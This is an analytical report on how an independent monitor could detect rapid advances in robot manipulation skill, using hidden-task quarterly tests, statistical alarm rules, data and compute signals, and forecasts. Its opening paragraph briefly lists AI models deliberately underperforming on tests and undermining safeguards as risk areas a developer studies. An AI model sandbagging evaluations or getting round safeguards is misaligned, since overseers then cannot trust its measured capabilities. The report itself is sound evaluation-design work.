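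OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five further areas that the company is studying but does not yet formally track: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Autonomous replication is related to the dependence argument, but it concerns software copying itself onto other computers, not machines building computers. In OpenAI's newer governance document (OpenAI, 2026), written to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, "harmful manipulation" means influencing people, not handling objects.

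The EU code lets each developer define its own risk levels, so a company can comply without setting one for physical skill. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had no such threshold, although the company develops the Gemini Robotics models. The company does test whether those models recognise dangerous situations and instructions, but this measures judgement rather than how much a robot can do.

The robot makers' best-known commitments concern how their machines are used. Agility's enclosures and 1X's exclusion of families with young children are rules of this kind. In 2022, six companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility and Unitree, promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The promise applies at every level of robot skill and sets no threshold at which the companies would have to test more or warn anyone.

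## How a monitor could detect a rapid advance

The main AI developers' safety frameworks set no threshold for what a robot can physically do, so a monitor would have to decide for itself what counts as a rapid advance. The definition needs numbers, because many robot videos look like breakthroughs. Either of two events would be a reasonable trigger:

- Within three months, the best success rate on held-out tasks, which testers keep secret from developers, rises at least 15 points more than the earlier trend predicts. The tests take place in rooms the developers have never seen.
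- Within a year, the number of demonstrations that a policy needs to reach 80% success on a held-out task falls at least tenfold.

Both events concern transfer, which Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to useful robots. The number of demonstrations matters because it limits how quickly robots could take on many jobs. If a demonstration takes one minute, teaching a robot 1,000 jobs takes about 17,000 hours of human work at 1,000 demonstrations per job, but only about 17 hours at one demonstration per job.

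The comparison with the trend matters because ordinary progress is already fast. On RoboChallenge's generalist track, the best score rose from 18% to 45% in about eight months. Statisticians often measure such rises in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the difficulty of gaining a percentage point changes near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the best score gained about 0.5 a quarter. A policy that started at 30% and improved at the same pace would reach about 41% after one quarter, so 45% would be unremarkable and 56% would count as an event. Part of RoboChallenge's rise probably reflects developers preparing for public tasks, so the trend on hidden tasks may be slower.

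### Two claims of learning from one demonstration

In August 2026, two startups reported results that might already amount to such a fall in the number of demonstrations needed. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes ten short tasks, such as handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. The model received one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds for each task and, with no further training, succeeded 59% of the time on average. The demonstration normally includes a gripper's motions as well as images. After ten small training updates on about 50 demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. By the definition above, GEN-1.5 needs at most about 50 demonstrations.

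That is few compared with the 176 successful examples that Physical Intelligence used to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, but Generalist's tasks were simpler. Generalist reports a standard deviation of 10 points but not the number of trials. If that is the spread across tasks, each task probably had at least 20 or so trials, because with ten trials, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points. The company chose the tasks itself and says it did not engineer them into the training data, but the data could still have contained similar tasks.

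The success rates in Skild AI's *Introducing S1* are easy to misread because they are per step, not per task. S1 takes a single video of a person doing a task as its instructions. On tasks outside its training data, it succeeded 66% of the time, while a version trained on the same data but given written instructions succeeded 9% of the time. When the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that testers could grade the next one. If every step succeeded 66% of the time and the steps were independent, the robot would finish a three-step task without help 29% of the time and a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. To finish a 24-step task half the time, it would need to succeed at about 97% of steps.

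Skild AI's videos show S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making coffee and assembling a kit, in runs of up to ten minutes, but the company gives no success rate for whole tasks. In the plant example, the robot began working 11 minutes after staff started to record the demonstration. It would be remarkable if the robot could start most tasks that soon after a demonstration began.

How much S1 reduces the number of demonstrations needed depends on the success rate chosen. S1 reached 66% on a new task from a single video, while the version with written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations to match it. That is a roughly 380-fold reduction at a 66% success rate. With 2,000 demonstrations, that version reached 86%, and Skild AI hasn't shown that S1 can reach that rate with fewer. The definition therefore fixes the success rate at 80%.

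Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked either claim. Skild AI has not released S1's model weights or a paper, and outsiders have no way to send S1 tasks (van Weelie, 2026, *Skild AI launches S1*). According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, it is unclear how far S1's skills carry over to unfamiliar places and hardware.

Learning from one demonstration is also not entirely new. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* covers an earlier study in *Science Robotics*, in which researchers gave a robot one demonstration of each task. In July 2026, a month before the two announcements, *Robots Acquire Manipulation Skills in Seconds from a Single Human Video* (2026) reported 62% average success from one human video. Three groups reported success rates near 60% within two months, so the method probably works to some degree. But their tests differ too much to compare,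 and none used tasks that an outsider had kept secret.

The improvement was probably visible inside Generalist well before August. The company trained GEN-1.5 continuously for more than eight months, during which the number of training updates the model needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens and finally to one. A monitor with access to the unfinished model could have tracked this decline.

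### Early and late signals

Without that access, a monitor has to combine public signals that appear at different times. The table lists them roughly in order.

| Signal | When it changes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of robot data | Months or years before a new skill | Many hours of one repetitive job teach little |
| Training compute | Months before | Better methods need less of it, and companies rarely publish it |
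| Hiring and investment | Months before | Both follow expectations, which may be wrong |
| Success on held-out tasks | Weeks or months after a new skill exists | Developers may withhold their best models |
| Component orders | After buyers or investors are convinced | New designs can use more parts per robot |
| Robot prices | After production grows | Cheaper parts lower prices without any gain in skill |
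| Shipments | Six months or more after a decision to expand | Buyers may want robots for research or marketing |

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much data robots need. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision and language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data. At that rate of collection, he wrote, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

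| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, August 2025 | 9,000 | 1 |
| Skild AI's largest training run in its comparison, August 2026 | 100,000 | 11 |
| Package sorting by Ambi Robotics, over four years | 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Goldberg's estimate for language models | 880 million | 100,000 |

The GEN-1 figure comes from *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). It is more than 50 times the largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg could cite eight months earlier, and more than twice what Ambi's robots had recorded in four years. Closing the rest of the gap would take almost 11 more doublings, or about five years if the amount of data doubled every six months.

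However, the gap is a poor predictor of when robots will become capable. Nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models, and an hour of robot video is hard to compare with an hour of reading. The kind of data also matters. Ambi's 22 years of data show robots sorting packages, while Generalist records in homes, warehouses and factories. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi, argues that companies should use conventional engineering to help put robots to work and let them collect data on the job, as Ambi does.

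Skild AI trained two versions of a model on the same 100,000 hours of data, and one succeeded about seven times as often as the other on new tasks. With 1,000 hours, on tasks from the training data, the version with written instructions had been ahead by 53% to 43%. A monitor that counted only hours of data would have missed the difference in method. Skild AI also says it spends three dollars on checking data for every dollar it spends on collecting them, and that poor data can make a model worse.

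Compute figures are scarcer. Generalist says how long it trained GEN-1.5 but not on how many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a language model to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If robotics is similar, a company could greatly improve its model without using more compute.

Investment is easier to track. Skild AI has raised nearly $1.7 billion since 2023 (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*), but that total reflects what investors believed before S1 existed. Job advertisements can even be misleading, because a company that replaces teleoperators with videos of people working would advertise fewer jobs while collecting more data.

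Orders for reducers, the precision gears in robot joints, are probably the most useful late signal. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand, and they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible with one. Orders far above the no-surge projection would suggest that manufacturers expect a boom. But orders could also rise because each robot needs more reducers. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple. Shipment totals can also mislead. For example, sales of robotic lawn mowers have grown by more than 300% in a year, but this is little evidence of progress in manipulation.

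### A quarterly test with hidden tasks

Held-out tests give the earliest direct measure of skill. For a quarterly test, a monitor could write 50 tasks and set them up in ten homes and workplaces that no developer has filmed. Some tasks should require fast movement, fine finger control or long periods of work, where progress has lagged.

Each policy gets a written instruction and one demonstration, then makes four attempts at each task from different starting positions. The operators don't know which policy they are testing. A reference policy that never changes attempts the same tasks. Each policy needs 200 trials, which take about 17 hours at five minutes per trial, so testing five entrants and the reference takes 100 hours a quarter.

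Suppose that the best policy's true success rate rises from 30% to 45% between two tests. If all trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 200] = 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The rise is 3.14 standard errors. With the usual 5% false-alarm risk, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which leaves a margin of 1.18. The chance of detecting the rise is then about 88%.

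But trials of one task tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 200 trials give only as much information as 80 independent ones. The standard error grows to 7.6 points, the rise is 1.98 standard errors, and the chance of detecting it drops to about 51%. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for varied tasks. It means the success rate has a standard deviation of about 32 points across tasks, so the policy nearly always succeeds at some tasks and almost never at others.

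More tasks with fewer trials each would help much more than extra trials of the same tasks. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Tasks × trials per task | Total trials | Worth in independent trials | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 8 | 200 | 44 | 32% |
| 50 × 4 | 200 | 80 | 51% |
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 91 | 56% |
| 100 × 2 | 200 | 133 | 73% |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 88% |

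Running one trial per task is statistically best, but it would require inventing 200 tasks, buying the objects and writing a success criterion for each. Placing several tasks in the same home could also make their results correlated, which would reduce the statistical benefit.

A cheaper improvement is to keep most of the tasks from one quarter to the next. The calculations above assume a new set each time, so part of the noise comes from drawing easier or harder tasks. If the monitor repeats the same 50 tasks, and the old and new policies' results on them also have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of detection rises from 51% to about 73%. With a correlation of 0.8, it reaches about 91%. However, developers could learn the tasks. Replacing the ten oldest each quarter would be a compromise, since no task would stay in use for more than five quarters.

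The reference policy shows whether worn equipment or stricter judges have changed the scores. On an unchanged set of tasks, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point shift in the reference policy's score. Running the reference policy on each new task also shows how hard the new tasks are compared with those they replace.

Choosing the best of several scores also exaggerates progress. If five policies all have a true success rate of 30% and luck affects each one separately, the best of them will score about 36% on average, and the best of 20 such policies will score almost 40%. The monitor should therefore retest the leader on tasks it has not yet attempted before announcing a rise, which takes about two more days of robot time.

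### Adding up small rises

A monitor that compares each quarter only with the previous one has one chance to notice a jump. If it misses a jump from 30% to 45% and the figure then stays at 45%, the next comparison will show no change. It may also never notice a rise that takes several quarters.

A cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for checking the quality of factory output, avoids this by carrying evidence forward. Suppose that several earlier rounds have established a steady success rate of 30%, and that a quarterly score has a standard error of about 5 points. The monitor keeps a running total,

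S = max(0, previous S + score − 32.5),

and raises the alarm when S exceeds 10. Subtracting 32.5 instead of 30 stops the total from growing through luck alone. The following example shows a modest improvement.

| Quarter | Score | Score − 32.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 38 | +5.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 37 | +4.5 | 13.5 (alarm) |

A rule that raises an alarm only when a single score exceeds 40 would not have raised one all year. Both this rule and the cumulative-sum rule raise a false alarm about once every nine or ten years on average, so their detection speeds can be compared fairly. If the true rate rises to 35% and stays there, the cumulative-sum rule takes about four tests on average to detect the change, and the single-score rule takes nearly six. For a jump to 45%, both take between one and one and a half tests on average, so the cumulative-sum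 rule has no advantage.

In practice the expected score will rise too, so the monitor should subtract 2.5 plus the score that the trend predicts for that quarter, instead of a fixed 32.5. The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurately the monitor has estimated the trend, and would be much higher after only two or three rounds.

### Detection delay and factory lead times

If a new policy appears at a random time, the next quarterly test is six weeks away on average. Allowing for the occasional missed round, the monitor would report a jump from 30% to 45% after about two and a half months. A new robot factory in China takes at least six to nine months to build, so the warning would come several months before the first new factories opened.

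With one test a year, the same calculation gives a detection time of nearly ten months, which is longer than the factories need. A small rise, from 30% to 35%, would take about 11 months to detect even with quarterly tests. This delay matters less because a small rise is unlikely to set off a construction boom by itself.

The delay starts only when a monitor can test the policy. If a company keeps a new model private for six months and starts building a factory during that time, the factory could be producing robots before the alarm or soon after it.

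### Finding an acceleration in a capability index

Epoch AI proposes a more ambitious method for AI models in general. A monitor can plot the best model's score on Epoch AI's capability index over time and look for a point where the trend bends upwards. One way is to fit a single straight line to the data, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

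Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the rate of progress suddenly doubled, the best model after three months would be only 0.15 units above the old trend. Detecting a difference that small within two to three months, as Epoch AI did in its simulations, requires a lot of data. The simulations used an index that combined data from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

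A monitor would take longer to detect an acceleration from robot data. Suppose it has two years of quarterly results from the 50-task test. A score near 30% with a standard error of 5 points has an error of about 0.24 in log-odds, and extending the trend line adds more. If scores rise by 0.5 log-odds a quarter, as on RoboChallenge, and that pace then doubles, they would typically fall outside the margin of error after two quarters. If the initial pace is half that and then doubles, this would take three quarters. A monitor that started in early 2027 would also have to wait until 2029 to have two years of results.

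To do better, an index of robot skill would need several other things:

- More tests, with enough policies taking more than one of them to link their scores.
- Tasks that range from easy to very hard, because a policy that gained 1.0 in log-odds each quarter would go from 30% to 96% within a year and leave nothing to measure.
- The same policies on several robots. In RoboColosseum, the order of the policies changed from one robot to the next, so a single capability number per policy would hide much of what happened.
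- Results from failures and from developers' weaker models, since a table of the best published scores would give a distorted trend.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its index oversimplifies capability by treating it as one number. This is a bigger problem for robots, because walking and handling objects improve at different speeds. Separate indexes for the two would probably be more useful.

### What forecasters expect

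Denain and Rivière released ten robotics questions with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The table shows the October 2026 estimates for nine of them, taken from *Questions by exmateriae*, a Metaculus page that lists one user's questions.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
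| When will they build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When will general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| Will a national military or allied force deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |
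| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.3 | 15 |
| How many drone deliveries will the busiest year before 2031 bring? | 500 million | 12 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese firms ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

In a June copy of the Metaculus question, the estimate for computer assembly was August 2030, so it moved six months earlier in four months. But four more people had joined the 19 earlier forecasters, and a few newcomers can shift the estimate in such a small group. Forecasters also expect furniture assembly slightly before computer assembly, although Rivière and Denain graded furniture assembly lower in February. The two dates are too close for their order to mean much.

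The largest shift is on an older question with more forecasters. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters saw a 48% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, 112 forecasters put it at 74%. The rise came before the August announcements, so it reflects earlier progress, falling prices, or both. A robot that learns from video but fails a third of the time might qualify, depending on how Metaculus interprets the wording.

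Two other estimates, both from Metaculus, date from October 2025 and may have changed since. Forecasters estimated that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038 (Metaculus, 2024). On a separate question, 23 forecasters estimated that about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic work would be sold worldwide before 2031.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The panel's most relevant robotics forecast is for driverless cars, which it expected to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). To reach 20%, their share would have to double about once a year for six years. The panel also gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but that forecast concerns only non-physical work, according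 to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

A sudden shift in such forecasts could be an early signal, because forecasters read news that no benchmark covers. But forecasts can also lag behind progress. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected the best AI model to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Holson similarly expected his first list of humanoid tasks to last much longer than it did. A monitor should use forecasts to decide what to test next, but not as a substitute for testing.

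### Getting access to the models

A quarterly test can miss an advance if the company that made it doesn't take part. Companies have little reason to submit a model that might do badly in public, and some will want to keep a breakthrough secret from competitors. A monitor could publish the names of companies that decline and describe the best score as a lower bound on the state of the art. It could also buy any robot on the market and test it without the maker's help, but this would detect an advance only once it had become a product.

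In RoboArena, developers run their models on their own computers, so the robot's cameras send them images of every task. A secret task would therefore stop being secret after its first trial. The monitor could ask developers to delete the images, but it couldn't check that they had. Running the models on the monitor's computers would protect the tasks, but developers would have to trust the monitor with their models.

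A visit to the company may be the best compromise. The monitor's staff would bring a sealed box of objects, choose the room and the tasks, and watch every attempt. The company would use its own robot and computers, so companies whose policies run only on their own humanoids could take part. One robot could complete 200 trials in two or three working days. The company would see the tasks, so the monitor would have to retire them afterwards, and scores from different robots would not be directly comparable. But the monitor would learn whether a claim like Skild AI's holds up on tasks the company did not choose.

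General-purpose AI models are easier to test because many developers sell access to them. Since a new model can improve robots that are already in use, a monitor should test each major release on a robot within a few weeks, using the same arm, instructions and control software every time. It should also run each model with the best available control software and report both scores, because better software alone doubled the same model's successes in Robocurve's bottle test. At that test's prices, 200 attempts would cost $2,600 with the better software ($13 each) and about $33,000 with the older software ($164 each).

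Robot time would be fairly cheap, at $80,000 a year for four rounds of 100 hours with two operators at $100 an hour each. Writing new tasks, maintaining the robots and negotiating with companies would probably cost several times as much, because that work needs permanent staff.

Governments are the most natural funders because they would use the warning, and a standards agency such as NIST already has experience with test rigs. Philanthropic funders could start sooner. Insurers have a commercial reason to learn how reliable robots are, and American insurers already pay for independent crash research at IIHS. Robot companies could contribute too, but a monitor that depended on their fees might hesitate to publish a poor score or name a company that refused a visit. If companies do pay, a fixed levy on all of them would be safer than a fee for each test.
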